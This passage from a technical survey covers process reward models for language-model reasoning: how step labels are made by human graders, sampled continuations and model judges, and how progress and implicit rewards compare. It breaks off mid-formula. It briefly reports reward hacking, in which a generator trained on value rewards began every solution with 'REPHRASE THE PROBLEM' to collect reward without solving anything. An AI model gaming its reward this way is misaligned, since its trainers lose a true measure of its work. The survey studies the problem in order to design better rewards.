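Labelling steps is slow, especially for harder problems. Pandit and colleagues had 52 annotators grade 200 solutions by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 to 80 problems from recent olympiads and similar contests. Of the annotators, 35 had graduate degrees in mathematics or a related field. On average, a solution took 90 minutes to grade and 63 to review, and all 1,860 steps took over 500 hours. At that rate, labelling as many solutions as PRM800K contains would take one person about 190,000 hours, or nearly 100 years of full-time work.

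Most human step labels belong to proprietary projects, according to *StepWiser* (2025), so few people outside the companies that paid for them can build on them. PRM800K is public, but *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) criticises its coarse three-way labels and its restriction to mathematics. Lee and colleagues likewise point out that the belief that step-trained verifiers are superior rests mainly on evidence from mathematics and closely related fields.

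Graders also disagree, especially outside mathematics. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) studied systems that operate a computer through its screen, and compared automatic verdicts with human labels. Agreement was lower on the process than on the outcome in all three settings. The paper's explanation is that judging a process is more subjective, though a verifier that is worse at judging steps would produce the same pattern.

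High agreement can partly reflect how the researchers set up the task. *When Actions Go Off-Task* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.84 among three annotators who judged whether each of 2,264 computer actions stayed on the user's task. Another annotator had already removed uninformative steps, such as waiting or clicking on empty space.

### Long reasoning chains

The first-error convention cannot represent a solution that makes a mistake and then corrects it. The finer labels from *Beyond the First Error* can, as this solution to the duck problem shows:

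| Step | First-error convention | Labels that allow recovery |
|---|---|---|
| 3 + 4 = 7 eggs used | Correct | Correct |
| 16 − 7 = 8 eggs left | Incorrect | Incorrect |
| 8 × 2 = 16 dollars | No label | Incorrect (builds on the mistake) |
| Check: 7 + 8 = 15, so 9 eggs are left | No label | Correct (repairs it) |
| 9 × 2 = 18 dollars | No label | Correct |

A verifier trained only on labels up to the first error has no direct training for the cases in the last three rows. *Beyond the First Error* tested three open step-trained verifiers on solutions with correct final answers. The best verifier accepted 98% of solutions with no wrong steps, but 88% of those that contained a corrected mistake. For the other two, acceptance fell from 93% to 59% and from 79% to 27%. When the researchers tested a verifier trained on PRM800K on individual steps in long solutions, it accepted 96% of the correct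 steps, but roughly a third of all the steps it accepted were wrong.

Long chains also make it harder to decide what a step is. Splitting the text at blank lines can produce a huge number of fragments, many of them trivial. *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4 to group the fragments into sections, each covering one subtask. Its dataset, DeltaBench, contains 1,236 long solutions in mathematics, programming, the natural sciences and general reasoning, with an average of 16 sections each. Annotators with master's degrees or doctorates labelled every section, at a cost of about $15 per solution.

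These labels cover much of what PRM800K leaves out. Annotators marked errors throughout each solution, recorded whether each section helped reach the right answer, and judged whether the model's self-checks succeeded. About 27% of the sections were redundant, and about 68% of the self-checks were useless. The researchers chose solutions that were likely to contain errors, so both shares are probably lower in ordinary output.

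Pandit and colleagues chose a stricter rule for olympiad proofs. Any step that depends on an earlier mistake counts as wrong, even if its own logic is valid, and one wrong step fails the whole solution. Under this rule, Claude Sonnet 4 got over half of its steps right, but only 4 of its 72 solutions were entirely correct.

### Agents that use tools

An AI agent works through a series of actions, such as searching the web or running a command, and each action can serve as a step. However, Huang, Arokiaraj and colleagues (2026) note in *Annotrace* that annotation tools for text have no way to represent a tool call or one agent delegating to another, so the smallest unit to label remains unclear.

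Mistakes can also matter more for agents, because an agent can't take back an email or always restore a deleted file. For *AgentProcessBench*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) had experts label 8,509 steps in 1,000 agent runs. A step gets +1 if it is correct and clearly advances the task, 0 if it is reasonable but achieves little, and −1 if it is wrong or harmful. Unlike a positive label in PRM800K, +1 requires progress as well as correctness. After an error, each step that depends on it also gets −1 until the agent corrects the error or moves to an unrelated subtask.

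Two experts labelled each run independently and agreed on 89.1% of steps, with a kappa of 0.767. Both could see the same suggested labels from three language models, and this may have raised their agreement. But the final labels matched those suggestions only 67–72% of the time, so the experts did not just copy them.

Successful runs also contained wrong steps, between 3.8% and 14.0% of steps depending on the set of tasks, so here too the outcome does not reliably show whether the steps were correct. The smallest of the five models completed the fewest tasks but had a relatively high share of correct steps, because it gave up early on hard tasks and had less chance to make mistakes. A verifier that ranked runs by their average step score could therefore favour runs that gave up early.

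Pandit and colleagues, He and colleagues, and Fan and colleagues built their datasets, of 200 to 1,236 solutions or runs each, to test verifiers. For training data, developers increasingly let models do most of the labelling and have people check it. In *Rewarding the Scientific Process* (2026), which trains a verifier for data-analysis agents, language models assign the step labels and human experts check them before the researchers scale up. MedS3, a medical system in Zheng and colleagues' survey, starts from about 8,000 examples that people selected and expands them automatically. Automation makes much larger training sets practical, but automatic step labels can still be less reliable than human ones, as *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) notes.

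## Step labels from sampled continuations

A language model can label a step by finishing the solution from that point several times. If some of these continuations reach the known answer, the step counts as good. Researchers need only an answer key and computing time, so they can label hundreds of thousands of solutions. But the label depends on how well the model finishes the solution, and a wrong step can get a better label than a correct one.

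### Hard labels, soft labels and value

Researchers call the model that finishes the solutions the completer. They cut a solution off after step $t$, have the completer sample $N$ continuations, and compare the final answers $a_1, \dots, a_N$ with the known answer $a^*$. A soft label is the share of continuations that succeed, and a hard label is 1 if at least one succeeds:

$$y_t^{\text{soft}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}(a_j = a^*), \qquad y_t^{\text{hard}} = \max_{j}\, \mathbb{1}(a_j = a^*).$$

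Both kinds of label can go wrong, as three invented steps with eight continuations each show:

| Step | Correct? | Continuations that succeed | Soft label | Hard label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 + 4 = 7 eggs used | Yes | 8 of 8 | 1 | 1 |
| 16 − 7 = 8 eggs left | No | 3 of 8 | 0.375 | 1 |
| The right change of variables in an olympiad problem | Yes | 0 of 8 | 0 | 0 |

After the wrong egg count, the completer rechecks the subtraction in three of its eight attempts, finds that 9 eggs are left, and gets 18. The change of variables is the key to the olympiad problem, but the completer can't do the algebra that follows. The hard labels are wrong for both steps, and the soft labels rank the wrong step above the correct one.

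The labels go wrong because they estimate value rather than correctness. Value is the probability that a particular completer $\pi$, continuing from the partial solution, reaches the right answer:

$$V^{\pi}(q, s_{\leq t}) = \Pr(\text{right final answer} \mid q,\, s_1, \dots, s_t,\, \pi).$$

A step's value depends on the completer. A stronger completer might succeed five times out of eight after the change of variables, which would fix that label. But it might also correct the wrong egg count every time, which would raise that step's soft label from 0.375 to 1. A completer that never checked its work would succeed 0 times out of 8 after the wrong count, which would give that step the right label. A stronger completer therefore labels fewer correct steps as bad but more wrong steps as good. One that could solve every problem regardless of the preceding steps would label every step as good.

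Value can also recover after a mistake, whereas the usual definition of correctness, given in *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026), treats a partial solution as erroneous from its first wrong step onwards, whatever follows. The literature calls both kinds of verifier "process reward models", as *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) notes, so readers can't tell from the name alone what a verifier has learned to predict.

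*One-Token Verification for Reasoning Correctness Estimation* (2026) confirms that an answer-trained verifier that gives a score after every step also learns to predict value. Training on soft labels therefore has the same target when the completer and the generator are the same model, but sampled continuations estimate that value from several attempts per step instead of one.

Labels from continuations also share the main weakness of final-answer labels, because a completer that guesses the right answer counts as a success. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* notes that these labels still depend on a known final answer, so the method can't label the steps of a proof.

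### Math-Shepherd

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) set the pattern for later work with *Math-Shepherd*. They sampled 15 solutions per training problem from each of several small generators and removed duplicates, which left about 170,000 solutions for GSM8K and 270,000 for MATH. They then used a seven-billion-parameter completer to sample eight continuations from every step. They trained their verifiers on hard labels, mainly for convenience, and scored each solution by its lowest step score.

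With 256 candidates per problem, this verifier beat one trained on final answers for all three large generators in the main comparison. Its lead was 0.7 to 1.4 percentage points on GSM8K and 1.7 to 4.1 points on MATH. With the strongest generator, DeepSeek-67B, it reached 93.3% on GSM8K and 47.0% on MATH.

The verifier also did better on MATH than one trained on PRM800K, the human-labelled dataset, but this does not show that the automatic labels were better. The researchers had four times as much data, and their solutions came from models like the ones they tested, whereas GPT-4 wrote the solutions in PRM800K.

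Wang, Li and colleagues checked the labels against 160 GSM8K steps they had annotated by hand. With four continuations per step, the hard labels were right 86% of the time. More continuations made the hard labels less accurate, which they attribute to wrong steps being labeled positive.

This decline is expected from the definition of a hard label. If the completer recovers from a wrong step one time in ten, the chance that at least one of $N$ continuations succeeds, making the hard label positive, is $1 - 0.9^N$. That is 34% with four continuations, 57% with eight and 81% with 16. Soft labels don't have this problem, and they moved closer to the human labels as the number of continuations grew. Even so, verifiers trained on the two kinds of label performed about equally well.

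The labels got markedly worse when the researchers trained the completer without the questions that the 160 steps came from.

### OmegaPRM and the search for the first error

Continuing eight times from every step takes a lot of computation, because a ten-step solution needs 80 continuations. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reduces the number with OmegaPRM, which uses binary search to find only the first error.

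Take an eight-step solution with a wrong final answer:

1. Continue eight times from the midpoint, step 4. Two continuations succeed, so the first four steps count as correct and the search moves to the second half.
2. Continue from step 6. Four succeed, so the error must come later.
3. Continue from step 7. None succeeds, so step 7 is the first error.

The search needs 24 continuations here instead of 64. In general, for a solution of $T$ steps, the number grows with $N \log_2 T$ instead of $N T$.

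The shortcut works only if no continuation succeeds after an error and at least one succeeds before it. If step 3 is wrong and one continuation from step 4 repairs it, the search moves to the wrong half and labels the first four steps correct. Luo and colleagues reduced this risk by first attempting every question 32 times and discarding those that the model always or never solved. The completer can often repair a wrong step on the easiest questions, and it may fail even after correct steps on the hardest.

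OmegaPRM also stores the continuations in a tree and reuses them. Its search gives priority to continuations that reached a wrong answer from a partial solution with a high success rate, because they contain mistakes the model usually avoids. Lightman and colleagues chose convincing wrong answers for their human graders for a similar reason. With the same amount of computation, OmegaPRM produced 15 million labels, 75 times as many as the 200,000 from the step-by-step method. The researchers trained on a random 1.5 million of them.

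The main result was a rise in accuracy on MATH from 51% to 69.4% for a version of Gemini Pro, using a verifier-weighted vote over 64 samples. A plain majority vote over the same number of samples gave 67.2%, so the verifier added 2.2 percentage points. Weighting the vote with a verifier trained on PRM800K instead gave 67.6%.

### Continuations, a model judge and human graders compared

Zhang and colleagues, of Alibaba's Qwen team, made the most informative comparison of label sources. They trained verifiers from the same seven-billion-parameter model on four sets of step labels. Two sets, the public Math-Shepherd data and a larger set of their own, came from continuations. For the third, a 72-billion-parameter model judged each step of the solutions in that larger set. The fourth was PRM800K.

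They tested each verifier in two ways. Best-of-8 is the share of final answers that are right, averaged over seven benchmarks, when the verifier chooses among eight solutions. The ProcessBench score, F1, is $2ab/(a+b)$, where $a$ is the share of flawed solutions in which the verifier finds the exact first error and $b$ is the share of correct solutions that it accepts. A verifier can't get a high F1 by accepting everything or rejecting everything.

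| Source of step labels | Training solutions | Best-of-8 | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuations (Math-Shepherd data) | 440,000 | 64.3 | 28.9 |
| Continuations (Qwen data) | 860,000 | 65.9 | 40.1 |
| Model judge (same Qwen solutions) | 860,000 | 65.3 | 46.5 |
| Human graders (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 64.9 | 56.5 |

The last three rows rank in opposite orders on the two measures. The verifier trained on human labels was the best at finding errors, with less than a third of the data, but the worst at choosing right answers in best-of-8. Best-of-8 measures only whether the chosen final answer is right, and continuation labels train a verifier to predict that, so such a verifier can score well even if it overlooks flawed reasoning.

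The best-of-8 scores, though, are within one point of each other, and all are below the 66.2 from a plain majority vote. The 16-point gap on ProcessBench is much stronger evidence of a difference.

Continuation labels worked well on school problems but poorly on olympiad problems. On GSM8K, the Qwen continuation labels gave the best F1, 74.0, compared with 68.2 for human labels. On OlympiadBench, they gave an F1 of 19.4, compared with 50.7 for human labels, and the verifier accepted only 41% of the correct solutions. A completer can nearly always finish a school problem after a correct step. But it often fails on an olympiad problem even when the steps so far are correct, so a verifier trained on its labels learns to treat difficult reasoning as wrong.

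The comparison between continuations and the model judge is the fairest because both methods were used to label the same solutions. Part of the advantage of human labels may come from the solutions in PRM800K, many of which Lightman and colleagues had selected to expose a verifier's mistakes.

Zhang and colleagues also looked separately at the ProcessBench solutions that have a correct final answer but a wrong step. Averaged over the four benchmarks, the verifier trained on the Math-Shepherd data found the error in 3.8% of these solutions, and the one trained on PRM800K found it in 38.2%. Step labels from continuations therefore do little about the false positives that made final-answer labels suspect.

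### Filtering by agreement

Labels from continuations and labels from a model judge tend to be wrong in different ways. A completer can repair a wrong step, so the error goes undetected, while a judge reads the step itself but may miss a subtle error. Zhang and colleagues therefore kept a solution only if both methods placed the first error at the same step or both found no error.

This consensus filter kept about 40% of the 860,000 solutions. The verifier trained on this subset did much better on ProcessBench than the one trained on all the continuation labels, and about as well as the one trained on all the judge's labels. The filter can't remove mistakes that both methods make, and it probably discards many hard solutions, because the two methods are most likely to disagree on those.

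For their released verifier, the researchers applied the filter to three million solutions and kept half. The seven-billion-parameter version scored 73.5 on ProcessBench and 67.6 on best-of-8, finally beating majority voting. It also identified the error in 53.9% of the flawed solutions with right answers. Part of this gain comes from the judge's ability rather than the continuations. In *SCAN*, Ding, Shi and colleagues (2025) classify such filtering as a way to transfer a large model's skill to a smaller one.

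### How many successes a step needs

In the worked example, the wrong egg count gets a positive hard label because three of its eight continuations succeeded. Requiring at least four successes would correct the label, but Zhang and colleagues tested thresholds from one-eighth to seven-eighths on their three million solutions and found that stricter thresholds made the verifier worse on both measures. The best rule was to count a step as wrong only if all eight continuations failed.

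A stricter threshold also labels more correct steps as negative examples. If the completer has a one-in-four chance of reaching the right answer from a correct but difficult step, it will succeed at least once in eight attempts 90% of the time, but at least four times only 11% of the time. On hard problems, the stricter rule could easily do more harm than good.

*Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (2026) seems to conflict with this finding. It argues that positive labels based on very few successes act like flipped labels and harm training, because those successes often come from a later self-correction. Both findings could hold if it is best to leave such steps out, rather than relabel them as wrong, as Zhang and colleagues did in their threshold test.

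The evidence on hard and soft labels is also mixed. Luo and colleagues found that models trained on soft labels classified steps with 70.1% accuracy, against 63.3% for hard labels. Zhang and colleagues found little difference before filtering and a clear advantage for hard labels afterwards. Soft labels distinguish a step with one lucky success from a step with eight, which is useful while the data contain many doubtful positives. Once a judge has removed most of those, soft labels mainly give lower scores to correct steps that are hard to continue from.

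### Reading the score at the last step

Multiplying step scores makes sense for a verifier trained on human labels, because each score estimates the chance that a step is correct given that the earlier ones are. But the value after a step is already an average over everything the completer might write next, so it includes the risk of later mistakes. Multiplying the values counts the same risk again at every step.

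Two invented solutions show the effect:

| Solution | Scores after each step | Product | Minimum | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard start, right answer | 0.3, 0.5, 0.8, 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Easy start, slip at the end | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.4 | 0.29 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Ranking by the product or the minimum favors the solution with the slip, because the other started where success was unlikely. Only the last score reflects how each solution turned out. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, the last score was clearly the best rule for verifiers trained on continuations, while the product and the minimum were better for those trained on human or judge labels.

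However, nothing remains to be written after the last step, so the value there is the probability that the final answer is right. Used this way, the verifier does the same job as an answer-trained one, and an accurate version would give candidate E in the duck problem the highest possible score. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this is not what a step-trained verifier was originally meant to do.

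### Correcting the labels

Several methods from 2025 and 2026 try to make continuation labels more accurate. Ding and colleagues first studied where the labels go wrong by comparing labels from four completers with the human labels in ProcessBench. The completers placed the first error too early mostly on questions they rarely solved. The stronger Qwen models placed it too late mostly on questions they usually solved, because they could repair the error and still reach the correct answer.

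Their correction divides the success rate from a step by the completer's success rate on the whole question and caps the result at 1. If a weak completer solves a question 40% of the time and succeeds from a given step 30% of the time, the label is 0.75. A strong completer with rates of 80% and 60% gives the same label. The method uses these adjusted labels only for the last steps before the apparent first error, where labels are least certain, and uses hard labels elsewhere.

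A 1.5-billion-parameter completer produced useful labels with 6% of the usual compute. After adding data from two larger completers, Ding and colleagues got an F1 of 59.1 on ProcessBench, compared with 56.5 for a verifier trained on PRM800K. But on OlympiadBench, their verifier rejected about half of the correct solutions, while the PRM800K verifier rejected about one in eight. Ding and colleagues' verifier found more errors partly because it raised many more false alarms.

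In *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026) use a language model to check whether each successful continuation explicitly corrects the step in question. If it does, the continuation counts as a failure for that step. In the duck problem, the three continuations that recheck the subtraction would count as failures, so the wrong step would get the label 0.

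They measured label quality on human-labelled steps from PRM800K. Across seven Qwen models, ordinary hard labels matched the human ones on only 61–67% of steps, and larger models did no better than smaller ones. This is far below the 86% that Wang, Li and colleagues found, probably because MATH is harder than GSM8K. The check for repairs raised agreement to 67–71%.

Xie and colleagues retrain the verifier several times to deal with correct steps from which the completer can't finish the solution. Whenever the verifier's score for a step is far from the label, the score replaces the label in the next round. ProcessBench F1 rose from 30.4 with ordinary labels to 44.3 with the check for repairs and 57.4 after retraining. One solution treats 481 as prime, although it is 13 × 37. The first verifier gave this step 88.9 out of 100, and the final verifier gave it 35.8.

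A further source of error is the small number of continuations. If the true value is 0.5, a soft label based on eight continuations has a standard deviation of about 0.18. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability*, therefore train the verifier to predict a range of plausible values instead of a single one. It outputs a mean $\mu$ and a concentration $\kappa$, which is higher when the verifier is more certain. Training maximises the probability of the observed count of $K$ successes in $N$ continuations,

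$$p(K \mid N, \alpha, \beta) = \binom{N}{K}\frac{B(K+\alpha,\; N-K+\beta)}{B(\alpha, \beta)}, \qquad \alpha = \mu\kappa, \quad \beta = (1-\mu)\kappa,$$

where $B$ is the Beta function. A confident prediction far from the observed share costs a great deal, and an uncertain one costs less.

On mathematics problems with images, this raised best-of-16 accuracy by an average of 1.3 to 3.4 percentage points, depending on the verifier's underlying model. Some of the gain may come from the selection rule, which also penalises solutions with many uncertain steps. The verifier detected wrong steps about as well as before. That fits the distinction between value and correctness, because better statistics improve the estimate of a step's value without making value a better measure of correctness.

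### Labels without continuations

Other methods avoid the cost of continuations altogether. Lee, Hong and Lee (2026), in *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information*, measure how a step changes the probability that a model assigns to the right answer $A$, compared with $M$ plausible wrong answers $\tilde{A}_m$:

$$r = \log\frac{p(A \mid q, s)}{p(A \mid q)} - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \log\frac{p(\tilde{A}_m \mid q, s)}{p(\tilde{A}_m \mid q)}.$$

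A good step in the duck problem should make the correct answer, 18, more likely and wrong answers such as 26 less likely. The model computes these probabilities without writing out any continuations. Labelling this way took 84% less time and generated 98% fewer tokens than sampling eight continuations from each step. Without the comparison with wrong answers, the trained verifier ranked correct steps above wrong ones less often than random guessing would.

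The verifier trained on the new labels had an F1 of 34.6 on ProcessBench, compared with 27.7 for one trained on continuation labels for the same solutions. Using continuations for the first step only, where the probabilities are least reliable, raised F1 to 36.8. These scores are low compared with those of verifiers trained on human labels, though this verifier was smaller and had only 80,000 training solutions. The new labels still measure whether a step moves the model towards the known answer, so they give much the same kind of signal as continuation labels but take less compute.

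*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has the verifier write its own step labels. The verifier reasons about a solution, marks each step as valid or invalid, and then predicts whether the whole solution is correct. Training rewards only the final prediction. A verifier that checks the steps properly should predict the outcome more accurately, so training should favour careful checking. As with answer-trained verifiers, this works only where wrong steps usually lead to wrong answers. If the outcome label comes from the answer key, a verifier loses the reward when it rejects a solution that reaches the right answer through flawed steps.

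## Rewarding progress, and whether training needs step labels at all

Labels from sampled continuations estimate the value of a partial solution, its chance of ending in the right answer, so a step can score well simply because the steps before it were good. Progress removes that head start by subtracting the value before the step from the value after it:

$$A^{\mu}(s_t) = V^{\mu}(q, s_{\leq t}) - V^{\mu}(q, s_{<t}),$$

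where $\mu$ is the model that continues the solution. In reinforcement learning, the usual name for this quantity is the advantage of the step. Measuring progress this way takes continuations and an answer key. Other methods get step rewards from final-answer labels with no continuations at all, which raises the question of whether anyone needs to label steps. The answer depends on whether the aim is right answers or sound reasoning.

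### One solution scored three ways

Take an invented solution to the duck problem, and suppose the model that continues it has a value of 0.2 before the first step.

| Step | Correct? | Value after the step | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan: count the eggs left, then multiply by the price | Yes | 0.5 | +0.3 |
| 3 + 4 = 7 eggs used | Yes | 0.9 | +0.4 |
| Sixteen is an even number | Yes | 0.9 | 0 |
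| 16 − 7 = 8 eggs left | No | 0.6 | −0.3 |

Correctness labels mark the first three steps as correct and the last as wrong. Scoring by value gives the remark about even numbers the same score as the useful addition. It also scores the wrong subtraction above the plan, because the plan came when success was still unlikely. Scoring by progress ranks the addition first and the plan second, and it gives the remark zero and the subtraction a negative score.

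Progress still doesn't measure soundness. Suppose the solution ends as candidate E does, with 8 × 2 = 18. The answer is now right, so the value rises from 0.6 to 1, and this second slip gets +0.4, as much as the correct addition. The progress of all the steps also adds up to the final result (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one) minus the starting value, here 0.8. Every solution that reaches the right answer therefore gets the same total, whether or not its reasoning is sound.

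### Choosing the model that measures progress

In *Rewarding Progress*, Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) proposed using progress as a reward for both search and reinforcement learning. Their stated aim is to find correct final answers, and they point out that a generator may need trivial, repetitive or even incorrect steps to reach them.

Their case against value starts from beam search, which builds several solutions at once. In each round, the system samples a few possible next steps for every partial solution and keeps only the best-scoring results. In their example, one next step lowers its solution's chance of success by 0.05, and another raises its solution's chance by 0.20 from a less promising start. Ranking by value keeps the harmful step and throws away the helpful one. They therefore score each step by

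$$V^{\pi}(q, s_{\leq t}) + \alpha\, A^{\mu}(s_t),$$

where $\pi$ is the generator, $\mu$ is a separate model called the prover, and $\alpha$ sets the weight on progress.

The prover has to be a different model from the generator. In reinforcement learning, the generator samples solutions, and training makes the better-rewarded choices more likely. Standard methods already compare the expected result after each step with the average result from the same point, and this difference is the generator's own progress. If the generator were also the prover, the progress reward would add the same quantity again and push the generator in the same direction as the final-answer reward alone.

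A very weak prover fails after almost every step, and a very strong one succeeds after almost every step. Either way, progress is close to zero and tells the generator nothing. One way to adjust the strength is to give the generator $K$ attempts and pick a right one if there is one, which turns a value of $v$ into $1-(1-v)^K$. Here is what happens to a step that raises the generator's own value from 0.1 to 0.3:

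| Attempts by the prover | Value before | Value after | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.42 |
| 32 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.03 |

Giving the prover four attempts doubles the signal, but giving it 32 nearly erases it. This matches the experiments with a two-billion-parameter Gemma model, in which a prover with four attempts guided search better than one with two or 32.

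Setlur and colleagues also prove a lower bound on how much one small training update improves the generator. Up to a constant, and for learning rate $\gamma$, it is

$$\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s}\Big[\operatorname{Var}_{a\sim\pi}\big[A^{\mu}(a)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[A^{\mu}(a)\,A^{\pi}(a)\big]\Big],$$

where $s$ is a partial solution and $a$ a possible next step. The variance is large when the prover's progress differs a lot between the steps that the generator might write. The other term turns negative when the prover and the generator disagree about which steps help. Nothing here requires the prover to be the better problem-solver. In the tests, a 27-billion-parameter generator did better with a nine-billion-parameter prover than with a prover of its own size.

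### What progress rewards gained

Setlur and colleagues trained verifiers to predict the prover's progress, then tested them on MATH with three sizes of Gemma model. Beam search with these verifiers was over 8% more accurate than best-of-n with a verifier trained on final answers, and 1.5 to 5 times as compute-efficient. Part of this gain comes from searching step by step. When the same scores were used only to rank complete solutions from the nine-billion-parameter generator, the gain at 128 candidates was about 4%.

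In reinforcement learning, adding progress rewards raised test accuracy by about 7% over final-answer rewards alone and needed roughly a sixth as many samples. The smallest model was the best prover for both generators in this test. The generators soon improved past it, but its rewards kept helping.

Rewarding the prover's value instead of its progress led the generator to begin every solution with "REPHRASE THE PROBLEM", and training never recovered. Restating a question leaves its value unchanged, so on an easy question, where the value is already high, the generator got a high value reward without solving anything. A progress reward would have given it nothing for the restatement.

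Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, give a theoretical reason for the difference. Total progress equals the final result minus a constant, so the generator that maximises progress also maximises right answers. They prove this for progress measured under any prover. For value, they construct a problem in which the generator with the highest value rewards falls short of the best possible result by at least a third of the maximum. The theorem describes where perfect training would end up, so the choice of prover can still affect how fast training gets there, which the bound from Setlur and colleagues describes.

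### Implicit rewards from a ratio of probabilities

Multiplying a language model's token probabilities gives its probability for the whole solution. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, use this to get step rewards from final-answer labels. They take two copies of a language model and keep one fixed as a reference, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. They train the other, $\pi_\theta$, so that the score

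$$r(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

is high for solutions $y$ with a right answer and low for the rest. The constant $\beta$ sets the scale. The logarithm of a product is a sum, so the score splits into one term per token, and the reward for a step is the sum over its tokens:

$$r_t = \beta \sum_{i \in \text{step } t} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_i \mid y_{<i})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i \mid y_{<i})}.$$

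Suppose the reference gives "8" a probability of 0.4 after "16 − 7 =", and the trained copy gives it 0.1. With $\beta$ = 0.05, as in the experiments, that token contributes 0.05 × ln(0.1/0.4), or about −0.07.

Yuan and colleagues prove that the running total after step $t$ equals

$$\beta \log \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid y_{\leq t})}\, e^{r(y)/\beta},$$

which lies between the average and the highest score among the reference model's continuations. Soft labels use the average and hard labels the best result, so the implicit reward sits between the two. This is less of a guarantee than it sounds. The equation concerns the learned score $r$, not the correctness of the answer, and it holds for any pair of language models, even untrained ones. Whether a high step reward means anything depends on how well the training went.

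The experiments used 33,000 mathematics problems with eight solutions each. Each verifier chose from 4, 16 or 64 solutions from three generators. The table shows the average share of correct answers on MATH.

| Verifier | Right answers |
|---|---|
| Implicit rewards, trained on pairs of right and wrong solutions | 50.4% |
| Implicit rewards, trained with cross-entropy | 48.4% |
| Continuation labels (Math-Shepherd method, same problems) | 47.8% |
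| The reference model's own probabilities, no verifier training | 45.8% |
| No selection | 39.1% |

With cross-entropy training, the implicit verifier was only slightly better than the one trained on continuation labels, but it took about 1/39 as much computation for data collection and training. The row for the untrained reference model shows that more than half of the gain from selection came from preferring solutions that an ordinary language model finds probable.

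Further training on continuation labels brought no benefit. Yuan and colleagues warn against concluding that step labels are useless, because those labels were noisy and a better training method might have made them more useful. Their tests also scored only final answers, so training on human step labels could still be better for finding flawed reasoning.

### Updating the verifier during training

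A fixed verifier becomes less reliable as the generator changes, because the generator starts to write solutions unlike those in the verifier's training data. *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with PRIME, a method that keeps updating the verifier as the generator trains. The generator samples several solutions to each problem, and a program labels each one by checking its final answer. These labels are used to update the implicit verifier, whose token rewards then help train the generator in the same round. Collecting new step labels this often would be far too expensive, so PRIME uses the answer labels it already has.

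For token $t$ of solution $i$, leaving out an optional discount on later rewards, the training signal is

$$A^i_t = \sum_{u \geq t}\left(r_\phi(y^i_u) - \bar r_\phi^{\,-i}\right) + \left(r_o(y^i) - \bar r_o^{\,-i}\right).$$

Here $r_\phi$ is the implicit token reward and $r_o$ is the result of the answer check. The terms with bars are averages over the other solutions to the same problem. A token gets credit for its own reward, the rewards of later tokens and the final result.

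Cui and colleagues used PRIME to train a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics and programming. After 240 updates it averaged 41.0% on seven benchmarks, compared with 36.9% for the same model trained on final results alone. PRIME reached the other run's training reward with 2.5 times fewer samples. The gains shrank when the researchers froze the verifier. A verifier that started as a copy of the generator worked better than one trained specially beforehand. As in the other experiments, the scores count right answers and passed tests, so they show that denser rewards speed up learning but not that the reasoning got sounder.

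### Mutual information and conditional probabilities

The contrastive mutual-information labels of Lee, Hong and Lee also reward change, measured by how far a step shifts a model's probabilities towards the right answer. The researchers compared them with labels for value and for progress on the same 80,000 solutions. On PRMBench, a benchmark for finding errors in individual steps, a verifier trained on value labels scored 38.8, one trained on Setlur and colleagues' combination of value and progress scored 49.6, and one trained on mutual-information labels scored 58.8. This is one of the few results on finding errors rather than choosing right answers, and progress clearly beat value. Progress labels also took 2.4 times as many tokens to produce, because two models had to write continuations.

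Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, start from the probability $h_t$ that step $t$ is the first from which the solution can no longer reach the right answer. Their conditional reward is

$$r_t = \log(1 - h_t), \qquad \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t = \log \prod_{t=1}^{T} (1 - h_t).$$

The sum is the logarithm of the product of step scores that Lightman and colleagues used to rank solutions. The training differs from theirs by pushing the whole product towards 1 for solutions with a right answer and towards 0 for the others. For wrong answers, it also raises the predicted probability of an error at the labelled first wrong step. Every reward is zero or negative, so a generator can't increase its total reward by adding empty steps.

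Conditional rewards guided beam search well. The table gives accuracy with a seven-billion-parameter Qwen generator and 100 samples:

| Verifier | MATH-500 | Gaokao 2023 (Chinese university entrance exam) |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional rewards | 64.1% | 48.4% |
| Answer-trained | 60.7% | 43.7% |
| Ordinary step-trained | 60.1% | 43.8% |
| Implicit rewards | 52.6% | 39.6% |

Implicit rewards rank last in this comparison, although Yuan and colleagues found them better than continuation labels. Neither ranking is final, because each group built its own version of the competing method, and Yuan and colleagues tested selection among complete solutions instead of beam search.

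Conditional rewards need step labels, which Zhang, Shan and colleagues took from the Math-Shepherd continuations. Their training also assumes that a solution with a right answer has never entered a wrong state. It therefore treats every false positive as an example of correct reasoning, as training on final-answer labels does.

### Do final answers carry enough information?

Comparing methods can't show whether final-answer data are too poor in principle or the algorithms just use them badly. Jia and colleagues study this by giving every step a hidden reward and showing the learner only the total for each solution. The learner picks the step rewards $\hat r$ whose totals best match the observed ones. Let $J(\pi)$ be the true average total for a generator $\pi$ and $J_{\hat r}(\pi)$ the average under the fitted rewards. With probability at least $1-\delta$, and up to a constant factor,

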